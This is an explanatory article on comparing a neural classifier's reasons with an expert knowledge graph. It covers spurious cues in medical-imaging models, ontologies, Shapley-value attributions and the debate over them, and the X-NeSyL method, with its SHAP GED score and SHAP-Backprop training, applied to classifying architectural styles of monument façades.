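# Checking a neural classifier's reasoning against an expert knowledge graph

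## Knowledge graphs, concepts and explanations: the background

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as photographs of buildings into architectural styles. Nobody writes down the rules it uses. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer, and the last layer produces one score per class. A knowledge graph is a set of human-readable statements, such as (horseshoe arch, is typical of, Hispanic-Muslim style). An expert graph is a knowledge graph in which specialists record what they consider good reasons for a classification. To check a classifier against an expert graph, a researcher finds out which properties of the input the classifier's output depends on and compares them with the properties in the graph.

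### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier can be accurate for reasons that no expert would accept. In a 2024 study led by Dartmouth Health, networks predicted from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer, although nothing in a knee joint shows this. Test images usually come from the same sources as the training images, so a cue that accompanies a class by accident in the training set also accompanies it in the test set. Test accuracy therefore does not reveal whether the classifier relies on such a cue.

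Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined one such case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays of patients without COVID-19 with 535 scans from an online collection of patients with and without the disease. They passed all the scans through PubMedCLIP, a network already trained on medical images, and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier reached 88.6 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to the groups with and without the disease. It classified all the older scans correctly, but its accuracy on the online collection was only 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients there without COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between PubMedCLIP's outputs for two COVID-19 scans to the text annotations on the images.

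Newer models have the same weakness. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to chest X-rays without findings, and ran four publicly available models on the results. Adding one disease also changed the predicted probabilities of the other diseases tested. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because for most added diseases other than an enlarged heart, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the edited images. But this does little to explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the prediction for hernia.

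The false cue can also be a real biological feature. University of Warwick research published in 2026 examined models that predict mutations in the cancer gene BRAF. The models rely on features that often accompany the mutation, and their predictions become unreliable when they do not occur together. According to ecancer, the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples across four types of cancer, and the models' headline accuracy was often high.

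The usual tool for finding such cues is a heatmap, an overlay that colours each pixel by its importance for the prediction. A heatmap suffices when the cue is a printed label in the corner of an X-ray, but most expert reasons are harder to see in one. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or both mattered. Heatmaps for other birds hardly help, since nearly all mark the head or upper body whatever the species. Achtibat and colleagues then computed a separate heatmap for each of the network's internal channels, and found that the dotted texture of the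 plumage contributed most to this prediction. An ornithologist can accept or reject dotted plumage as a reason, which isn't possible with only a coloured patch over the bird's head.

In the cases below, a concept is a property that people have a name for and that an input may or may not have, such as "dotted plumage". Expert graphs consist largely of statements about concepts.

### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

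In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define a knowledge graph broadly as a graph of data about the real world, with nodes representing entities and edges representing relations between them. They add that the definition remains contentious and that narrower ones exist. The simplest way to store such a graph is as a set of triples (entity, relation, entity), each of which is a labelled arrow from one node to another. Given a set $E$ of entities and a set $R$ of relations, the graph is a subset of $E \times R \times E$.

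When information is missing, the graph's builders leave the triple out, so a missing triple does not mean that the statement is false. If a classifier relies on a property that the expert graph does not connect with the class, the property may be a bad reason for the classification, or it may be a good reason that the experts did not record.

Triples hold simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile". A general statement such as "all capitals are cities" requires a logical axiom, and a knowledge graph with axioms is an ontology. A program can deduce from these two statements that Santiago is a city, although nobody entered that fact.

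Ontologies commonly use a family of formal languages known as description logics. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, explain the customary division of their axioms. The TBox, or terminological box, holds general axioms, for example that every mother is a parent. The ABox, or assertional box, holds facts about named individuals, for example that Julia is a mother. In symbols:

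- TBox: $\mathrm{Mother} \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Parent}$
- ABox: $\mathrm{Mother}(\mathrm{julia})$
- Deduction: $\mathrm{Parent}(\mathrm{julia})$

For a façade classifier, the TBox would contain what art historians know about arches and styles in general, and the ABox would contain what is present on one façade. Experts can write the TBox once, while the network has to supply new facts for the ABox for every photograph.

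An axiom of this kind adds conclusions but cannot reveal an error on its own. Krötzsch and colleagues warn that modellers often get this wrong. Suppose an ontology states that every son is male and that John is Julia's son. A database with the same rule as a constraint would report an error until someone entered John's sex, whereas the ontology implies that John is male. An ontology meant to expose a network's mistakes therefore also needs axioms that exclude something, for instance that no arch is both pointed and round. The relation "is typical of" is weaker still. A horseshoe arch may be typical of the Hispanic-Muslim style even if not every building with one belongs to that style, so a triple with this relation supports a classification but does not prove it.

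### Origins and current use

The idea draws on three fields. Neural-symbolic integration is the attempt to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. An early example, Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system of 1994, inserted logical rules into a network and then extracted rules from it. The semantic web, a project to annotate online data so that computers could interpret them, made ontologies a practical technology. The project did not achieve everything its proponents hoped for (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023, *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*), but ontologies regained popularity after Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. The third field, explainable AI, develops methods for finding out why a trained model produced a given output. How much combining ontologies with explainable AI helps users is still uncertain. *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência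 Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, a review of 31 articles by Maddalena, Baião and colleagues, concluded that ontologies tend to make explanations richer in meaning, but that empirical tests of the benefit remain limited.

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, an announcement of 16 November 2026, describes a project with funding from the US Department of Energy. The team is training networks to detect cracks, pores and other defects in photographs of welds, and is building knowledge graphs from welding rules and standards. Such a graph might include the rule that moving the electrode too fast causes porosity. When the network detects pores, the system is meant to use that rule to suggest a slower speed, which a welder then checks. A second case, with General Motors, concerns balancing an assembly line. The team is still building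 the system, and its graph is meant to supply the likely cause of a defect, whereas an expert graph in the sense used here tests whether the network detected the defect for a good reason. Both tasks still require a reliable way to get from the pixels of the photograph to the symbol "porosity".

### Linking activations to symbols

That step is the hard part because activations aren't labelled. A layer may produce 512 numbers for a photograph, with no indication that any of them represents "pointed arch". Grounding is the link between a symbol and whatever in the input or the network makes the symbol count as present. Engineers can build this link at three points.

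Designers can fix the meaning of a network's concept outputs before training, through the architecture and the labels. They reserve one output for each concept, and people annotate every training image with the concepts it shows. In a concept bottleneck model, the class prediction depends only on these outputs. The labels make the intended meaning of each output clear, but annotation is expensive, and the classifier cannot use anything the list of concepts omits.

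The link can be made during training by adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. This term grows as the network's measured reasons depart from the expert graph, so training pushes those reasons closer to the graph. The façade experiment does this, starting from a network that already has concept labels. The extra term acts on the reasons as measured, so a separate test is needed to show whether the computation behind them has changed too.

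Researchers can read concepts out of a network after it has been trained. They may look for units that respond to a concept, or train a mapping network, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. Both methods leave the original network unchanged and work on systems already in use. But a concept can be readable from the activations without influencing the output. Names that people assign by eye are also open to dispute. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they named their bird channels "red spot" and "black eyes" by subjectively interpreting sample images.

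None of the three approaches guarantees that a symbol means what its name suggests. A system can satisfy all the rules and predict the right labels even though it has learned the wrong concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

### Shapley values

Once the concepts have names, the next task is to measure how much each one mattered. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature of an input raised or lowered the prediction. Attributions for pixels form a heatmap, while attributions for concepts are something one can compare with the statements in an expert graph.

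A widely used way to compute attributions comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

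The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of adding features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages the effect of feature $i$ over all these orders.

For example, a model with two features, A and B, might output 0.2 with neither, 0.6 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half.

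| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two values sum to 0.7, the total change from 0.2 to 0.9. The combined effect of A and B is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging divides the surplus equally between them.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the main argument for using Shapley values on machine-learning models. They considered explanations that assign each feature a number and add these numbers up, and they required three properties. The numbers plus a base value must equal the model's output; a feature missing from the input must receive zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features,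 its number must not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. Computing them exactly can take too long, since $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, more than a million for twenty features, so Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP, a family of methods that estimate them. One of these methods, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values for all features at once by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on different subsets.

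The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most networks cannot take an input with missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common methods. One replaces the absent features with values from a reference set of other inputs, and the other averages the output over inputs that share the features still present. The two methods agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which architectural elements are not.

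The replacement and averaging methods can give different explanations of the same classifier. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a façade has a pointed arch and 0 otherwise, and ignores window tracery. Suppose also that half of all façades have pointed arches and that exactly those façades have tracery. For a façade with both, the replacement method gives the arch 0.5 and the tracery 0. The averaging method gives each of them 0.25, because knowing whether either element is present reveals whether the other is. If the expert graph lists both elements, the averaging method makes the classifier appear to agree with the experts on tracery, which it never uses. Methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every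 such method rests on assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the result.

### Correct, in agreement, faithful

The cases that follow examine whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation agrees with the expert, and whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network actually computes. The answers to these three questions can differ for a single image. If the COVID-19 classifier correctly flags a scan because of the printed text, an explanation that points to the text is faithful even though no radiologist would agree with it, while a radiologist would agree with an explanation that points to the lungs even though it misdescribes the network.

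In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a text classifier with a deliberately useless explainer, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, yet the highlighted words would be unrelated to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor gold labels from people, because both bring in ideas of what the model *should* do.

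An expert graph is a gold label of this kind. Its reasons form a gold-standard explanation, and agreement measures how well the network's measured reasons match them. Agreement is similar to plausibility, but it is stricter and its standard is written down. The comparison is still useful despite Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, because a supervisor wants to compare the model with what it should do. However, agreement may be low because the network relies on bad reasons, because the attribution method misdescribes good ones, or because the graph is incomplete. High agreement is evidence about the network only to the extent that the attributions are faithful.

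Faithfulness needs its own test, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common ones. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score drops when only the features named in the explanation are kept, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those features are deleted, so a large drop is good. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the score changes as the input changes slightly. The paper proves that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

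Redundant features can produce such a reversal. Suppose a façade has two identical arches, left and right, and a distinctive stone colour. The network's score is 0.9 with all three features or with the colour and one arch, 0.8 with one or both arches but not the colour, and 0.3 with the colour alone. One explanation consists of the left arch, and another consists of the colour. The arch does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the left arch lowers the score by 0.1, while keeping only the colour lowers it by 0.6. The colour does better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.1, while deleting the left arch has no effect as long as the right one remains.

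Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Shanklin and colleagues add that the purpose of the explanation should justify the choice of measure. For example, sufficiency is the right test for someone who wants to know whether the printed text alone would have produced the COVID-19 diagnosis, while someone who plans to erase the text from future scans should test comprehensiveness.

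## Monument façades: scoring a classifier's reasons against art historians' knowledge

X-NeSyL (explainable neural-symbolic learning) is a method for comparing a classifier's reasons with an expert graph and training the classifier to agree with that graph. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2022) tried it on photographs of historic buildings. The team includes an art historian at the University of Granada. The method turns the classifier's reasons for a photograph into a small graph and measures how far that graph departs from the experts' graph. The training procedure, SHAP-Backprop, relies on this measurement.

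### The photographs and the expert graph

The dataset, MonuMAI, contains 1,092 photographs of façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim (the architecture of Islamic Spain), Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Its 4,583 annotations, about four per photograph, mark architectural elements of 14 types. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues chose MonuMAI because these annotations link names such as "pointed arch" to parts of a photograph.

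The expert graph links each type of element to the style or styles it is typical of. Its links include:

- **Hispanic-Muslim:** horseshoe arch and lobed arch
- **Gothic:** pointed arch, trefoil arch (with three lobes) and ogee arch (with a double curve rising to a point)
- **Renaissance:** triangular pediment, segmental pediment (with a curved top) and serliana (an arched opening between two lower, flat-topped ones)
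- **Baroque:** broken pediment and Solomonic column (with a twisted shaft)
- **Renaissance and Baroque:** rounded arch, porthole and lintelled doorway (with a flat top)

A horseshoe arch therefore points to a single style, while a rounded arch only narrows the choice to two.

To compare the graph with numbers from a network, X-NeSyL converts it into a table with a row for each element and a column for each style. The entry is +1 if the experts link the two and −1 if they do not. Four of the rows look like this:

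| Element | Hispanic-Muslim | Gothic | Renaissance | Baroque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe arch | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Trefoil arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rounded arch | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Broken pediment | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A missing link in a knowledge graph leaves open whether two things are related, but the conversion to a table turns it into a −1, which has the same weight as a +1. For example, Islamic builders also used pointed arches, so it isn't absurd for a classifier to treat one as weak evidence for the Hispanic-Muslim style. This still counts as an error under the table because the experts listed the pointed arch only under Gothic.

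### From a photograph to fourteen numbers

EXPLANet, the classifier in X-NeSyL, works in two stages. The first is an object detector, a network that finds objects in a picture and gives each find a label, a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. It searches the façade for the 14 types of element. EXPLANet then adds up the confidences for each type. If $D_e$ is the set of finds with the label $e$, and $p_d$ is the confidence of find $d$, the total for that element is

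$$x_e = \sum_{d \in D_e} p_d.$$

The 14 totals form a vector, and in the second stage a small network predicts the style from this vector alone.

A total mixes the number of elements with the detector's certainty about them. In an example from Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, the rounded arch has a total of 1.35. No single detection can score above 1, so the detector must have found at least two rounded arches, but two detections at 0.675 and three at 0.45 would give the same total. The vector also omits each element's size and position on the façade.

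As in a concept bottleneck model, annotations fix the intended meaning of each number, and the class prediction depends only on these numbers. If the small network predicts different styles for two façades, their 14 totals must differ, so a researcher can treat the elements as symbols and ask how much each one contributed.

The layout also suits Shapley values. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that researchers generally apply SHAP to a vector of intermediate features rather than to an image. A photograph has far too many pixels for an exact calculation, but 14 elements have only 16,384 subsets, so a computer can run a network this small on all of them once someone has decided what replaces an absent element.

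### Drawing the classifier's graph

For one photograph, SHAP produces an attribution for every pair of an element and a style, 56 in all. The SHAP attribution graph reduces these numbers to a set of links. Let $\phi_{e,c}$ be the attribution of element $e$ for style $c$, and let $s$ be a threshold above which an element counts as detected. The algorithm goes through all the pairs and applies two rules:

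1. If $x_e > s$, it draws a link from $e$ to $c$ when $\phi_{e,c} > 0$.
2. If $x_e \le s$, it draws a link from $e$ to $c$ when $\phi_{e,c} < 0$.

The first rule covers elements detected on the façade. If a detected horseshoe arch raises the score for the Hispanic-Muslim style, the network associates the arch with that style. The second rule covers undetected elements. An undetected horseshoe arch still has an attribution because SHAP compares the façade with others, some of which have such arches. If not detecting the arch lowers the Hispanic-Muslim score, the network also associates the arch with that style.

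In the worked example, the threshold is 0.05, and the trefoil arch (0.2) and the rounded arch (1.35) exceed it. The algorithm draws six links, five of which agree with the expert graph. The sixth connects the trefoil arch to the Renaissance, but the experts consider trefoil arches typical of Gothic buildings. The expert graph has only three links for the two detected elements (trefoil arch to Gothic, and rounded arch to Renaissance and to Baroque), so at least two of the five correct links must come from elements that the detector did not find on this façade.

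The wrong link looks like a mistake in the network's idea of Renaissance architecture, but a network with the right idea can produce it too. Suppose the style score were a simple weighted sum of the totals. If SHAP replaces absent elements with values from a reference set of façades, the attribution is

$$\phi_{e,c} = w_{e,c}\,(x_e - \bar{x}_e),$$

where $w_{e,c}$ is the weight and $\bar{x}_e$ is the element's average total in the reference set. Let the trefoil arch have a weight of −1 for the Renaissance and +1 for Gothic, exactly as the experts would want, and let its average total be 0.3. The façade's total of 0.2 is above the detection threshold but below the average. The attribution for the Renaissance is then −1 × (0.2 − 0.3) = +0.1, and the algorithm draws a link to the wrong style. For Gothic the attribution is −0.1, so the correct link is missing.

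An average of 0.3 is plausible, since MonuMAI has about 0.3 annotations per photograph per element type. Whether the published example is such a case depends on the reference façades and on the network, which is more complicated than a weighted sum. For a weighted sum, setting each element's threshold to its average in the reference set solves the problem, because the two rules then recover the sign of every nonzero weight whose element has a total different from that average.

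### Counting the disagreements

SHAP GED, the score that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, measures the distance between the two graphs. GED stands for graph edit distance, which Bennetot and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques*, define as the number of operations needed to transform one graph into another. In general these operations can add or remove both nodes and links. Here the nodes have fixed names, and the comparison uses a projection of the expert graph, that is, the part of it that concerns the elements and styles in the classifier's graph. Only the links can then differ. If $A$ is the set of links in the SHAP attribution graph and $K$ is the set of links in the projected expert graph, the strict edit distance is

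$$d(A,K) = |A \setminus K| + |K \setminus A|.$$

The first term counts links that the classifier makes and the experts do not. The second counts expert links that the classifier lacks.

The description of SHAP GED in the X-NeSyL work matches only the first term. By that description, the façade with the trefoil arch scores 1, because the classifier's graph has one wrong link. The strict distance for the same façade is 3, because turning the classifier's graph into the projected expert graph takes one deletion and two additions. Readers who already know graph edit distance would expect a score of 3.

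Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that the average SHAP GED improved from 0.93 to 0.55. These averages could be counts of wrong links alone or strict distances, which also include missing links. If the façade in the example is at all typical, averages below 1 fit the count of wrong links better, but a set of façades with few missing links could produce them under either definition. If the figures do count only wrong links, the improvement is 38 fewer wrong links per hundred façades.

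If the score counts only wrong links, a classifier can get a good, low score by making few links of any kind. A network that gave the same answer for every façade would have attributions of zero throughout, so its graph would have no links and it would score a perfect 0 despite having learned nothing about architecture. But missing links arguably deserve some leniency. A network can recognize Gothic façades reliably by their pointed arches without using ogee arches, and an art historian would hardly call that a bad reason. Reporting wrong and missing links separately would distinguish a classifier with wrong associations from one that uses only a few of the right ones.

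### What the score can miss

Both versions of the score ignore the size of an attribution. A network that bases a Renaissance prediction almost entirely on a trefoil arch, with an attribution of 0.6, receives the same penalty as one that barely responds to the arch, with an attribution of 0.001, because each has one wrong link. Similarly, a network can get credit for a correct link to a horseshoe arch that has almost no influence on its prediction. Tiny attributions are also the most likely to change sign with a different reference set or, if SHAP only estimates the values, with a different random sample.

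The detection threshold also affects SHAP GED. In the worked example, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 would reclassify the trefoil arch as undetected, even though the network, the photograph and the attributions had not changed. The second rule would then link the arch to only those styles for which its attribution was negative. This would remove the wrong link to the Renaissance but might add other wrong links. Comparing two classifiers by SHAP GED therefore requires using the same threshold for both, and preferably checking that their order stays the same at other thresholds.

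A more serious gap is that the attributions explain how the small network gets from 14 totals to a style, but not how the detector gets from pixels to those totals. If most horseshoe arches in the training photographs had alternating red and white stones, the detector could learn to respond to the stripes. It would then report horseshoe arches on striped façades that have no such arches. These false detections would count as strong evidence for the Hispanic-Muslim style in the small network, and SHAP GED would score the link between the arches and the style as correct. Comparing the detector's output with the annotations would reveal the problem only if some test photographs showed stripes without horseshoe arches, or the arches without stripes.

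Weak detections can cause the same problem more subtly. A total of 0.2 for "trefoil arch" may come from a real arch in deep shadow, or from the detector responding slightly to Gothic-looking stonework around a window. The small network can use this slight response if it helps predict the style. The number is then still labelled "trefoil arch" but carries information about the style that has little to do with trefoil arches.

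Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues meant the score to show how close the model's explanation is to that of the people who validate it, but they did not test this with experts. A test could show art historians two explanations of the same prediction and record whether they prefer the one with the lower SHAP GED. The historians might well consider some errors much worse than others. The table gives −1 to both rounded arches and Solomonic columns on Gothic buildings, but Gothic buildings can have rounded arches, especially where builders reused older parts, whereas a Solomonic column on a Gothic façade would be bizarre.

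### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP GED relies on Shapley values, which a group of researchers in formal logic has criticized since 2023 as unsuitable for explaining classifiers. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) first set out to check how accurately the SHAP software estimates exact Shapley values. On classifiers simple enough for an exact calculation, the software almost never ranked the features in the same order as the exact values. EXPLANet has only 14 features, so it could avoid this problem by using exact values. But Huang and Marques-Silva also found that the exact values could be misleading.

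Their argument requires a definition of a relevant feature. For a given input, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the classifier's prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that an irrelevant feature can have a large Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones.

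Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, A and B. The model's output is:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 1 | 1 |
| **A absent** | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The input to explain has both features. When A is present, the output is 1 with or without B, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. We find the Shapley values by treating all four combinations as equally likely and averaging the output over whatever is unknown. The average is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only A is known to be present, 1.25 when only B is, and 1 when both are. Adding A first raises the average by 0.25, and adding A after B lowers it by 0.25, so the Shapley value of A is 0. Adding B first raises the average by 0.5, and adding B after A changes nothing, so the Shapley value of B is 0.25.

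This matters for SHAP GED because the attribution graph keeps only the sign of each attribution. In this example, its first rule would draw a link for B but not for A, even though A determines the output for this input and B does not. Changing how common the features are would not change their order, but it might add the missing link. If half of the inputs still had A but only one in five had B, A would receive 0.15 and B 0.4, and the graph would contain both links. The reference set can therefore determine whether a feature appears in the graph.

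The example uses two yes-or-no features, but Létoffé and colleagues obtain the same reversal in models they construct with continuous inputs and outputs, where small changes to the input cause only limited changes to the output. A neural network is therefore not exempt in principle. Constructed examples do not show how often the façade classifier is affected, however. Part of the critics' case is that it is hard to tell in advance when Shapley values can mislead, and *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) advises against their current definition in explainable AI for this reason.

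Defenders of SHAP usually start from its mathematical properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) again proves that Shapley values are the only explanation that satisfies the three requirements Lundberg and Lee proposed. Critics do not dispute the theorem. In *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) fault the function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The theorem applies once someone has chosen this function, but it does not determine which function to choose.

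The two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), which still uses SHAP, treats $v$ as something to choose carefully to fit the application. It notes that the original SHAP work used the averaging method for absent features, while the most common software uses the replacement method. The two methods give the same result for A and B, which are independent in the example.

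Another defence of SHAP rests on experience. In a 2025 paper quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, He and Shaposhnik acknowledge that some studies have found limitations but point to SHAP's proven usefulness, to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of work that relies on SHAP. Other researchers recommend that experts in the subject check SHAP's results. The critics consider such checks error-prone for complex models, and for SHAP GED they would also be circular. The score assumes that the attributions are right when it uses the expert graph to judge the network, so the same graph can't also show that they are right.

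A better defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. Relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction for one input, while a Shapley value measures how a feature shifts the output relative to a typical input. B does shift the output, by 2 among inputs without A. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero value or a relevant feature zero, so someone who doesn't accept relevance as the standard need not accept their verdict. In the façade graph, "is typical of" describes buildings in general and guarantees nothing about a single one, so an average over many façades is arguably a more natural measure to compare with it. The zero for A remains awkward, though, because it results from two opposite effects that cancel out.

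The critics' own remedy keeps Shapley's formula and replaces $v$ with a function that is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, A alone is sufficient and B alone is not, so A receives 1 and B receives 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, software that computes these corrected scores, with SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured how much the two rankings of the most important features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the top places more weight. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census records and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two. That is too strong for the iris data, but the rankings clearly differ on most of the datasets. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is more useful, because the two scores measure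 different things.

Corrected scores would not fit into the SHAP attribution graph without further changes. They are never negative, because adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, but the graph needs negative attributions to draw links for undetected elements. They also explain only the style that the classifier predicted, while the graph covers all four. EXPLANet's totals would also cause a problem because they can take any value. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against inputs in a sample that share the fixed values exactly. Hardly any other façade will have a total of exactly 1.35 for rounded arches, so that value alone would almost always pass as sufficient. A researcher would first have to convert the totals into "present" and "absent", and the result would again depend on a detection threshold.

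## Monument façades: training the classifier to agree with the experts

SHAP-Backprop, the training procedure in X-NeSyL, compares the style network's attributions with the art historians' table after each round of EXPLANet's training. Where the two disagree, it gives the detector's mistakes more weight. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to lower the classifier's SHAP GED without losing accuracy.

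### How SHAP-Backprop works

The detector's loss grows when it puts a box in the wrong place or gives it the wrong label. One pass through the training photographs is an epoch. In each epoch, SHAP-Backprop does the following:

1. It trains the style network on the element totals that the detector currently produces.
2. It computes the SHAP attribution of each element for each style.
3. It compares these attributions with the experts' table to obtain a misattribution.
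4. It multiplies the detector's loss by a weight that grows with the misattribution.

Let $K_{e,c}$ be the table's entry for element $e$ and style $c$, either +1 or −1, and let $\phi_{e,c}$ be the attribution. The misattribution is

$$m_{e,c} = \max(0,\; -K_{e,c}\,\phi_{e,c}).$$

It is zero when the attribution has the sign the experts want, and otherwise it equals the size of the attribution. Unlike SHAP GED, it therefore distinguishes large errors from tiny ones.

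The weight is either linear, $1 + \lambda m$, or exponential, $e^{\lambda m}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. It can apply to a single box, affecting only the element in that box, or to a whole photograph, where it increases the penalty for every detection error, including errors on elements that the style network uses correctly.

Suppose a trefoil arch raises the Renaissance score by 0.04. The table has −1 for this pair, so the misattribution is 0.04, and with $\lambda = 1$ the linear weight is 1.04. A detector loss of 0.50 on that arch then becomes 0.52. But if the detector already finds the arch perfectly, its loss is zero and stays zero after weighting, even though the style network still counts the arch towards the wrong style.

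So SHAP-Backprop does not minimize the misattribution directly. The linear weight adds a term $\lambda m L$ to the detector loss $L$, and the detector reduces that term by making fewer detection errors. The style network, which has the wrong association, trains on the style labels as before. Its associations change only if the detector starts to give it different totals.

Whether this helps depends on where the wrong association came from. If the detector reports trefoil arches on Renaissance façades that have none, the style network will learn to connect the two, and better detection removes the cause. If some Renaissance buildings in the training set do have trefoil arches from an earlier period, better detection will only confirm the connection. A penalty in the style network's own loss would act on both cases, but in the second it would make the network ignore a pattern that is really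 in the photographs.

The formula also conflicts with the SHAP attribution graph on undetected elements. If the lack of a horseshoe arch lowers the Hispanic-Muslim score by 0.1, the graph counts this as agreement with the experts, but the formula gives −(+1) × (−0.1) = 0.1, a misattribution. Applied to all 14 elements, the formula would penalize the classifier for sensible reasoning about what a façade lacks, so it should cover only detected elements.

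Errors in the attributions also carry over into the weights. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) applied the standard SHAP software to small networks whose connections can be inspected. On average, 47 per cent of the input features that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the hidden layer, so they could not have influenced the output. An exact calculation with the replacement method would give such a feature a value of zero, because replacing it never changes the output. With sampled estimates, SHAP-Backprop could increase the loss because of an element that the style network ignores.

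### Accuracy

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues first compared EXPLANet, without SHAP-Backprop, with other classifiers. They built one version with each of two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Two of the other classifiers, ResNet-101 (a standard 101-layer network) and MonuNet (an earlier network for the MonuMAI photographs), predict the style without naming any elements. The third applies the expert graph directly, with no training of its own.

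| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLANet with RetinaNet | 90.4% | 198 |
| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN | 86.8% | 190 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.9% | 186 |
| MonuNet | 83.11% | 182 |
| Expert graph alone | 54.79% | 120 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The test set was a fifth of the 1,092 photographs, about 218, and all five accuracies match a whole number of photographs out of 219. This suggests each accuracy comes from a single trained network, since an average over several training runs would rarely match a whole number.

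EXPLANet classified 12 more façades correctly than ResNet-101 when it used RetinaNet, and four more when it used Faster R-CNN. On a test set of this size, an accuracy near 87 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the four-façade difference means little. Neither result suggests that requiring the classifier to base its decision on 14 named elements made it less accurate.

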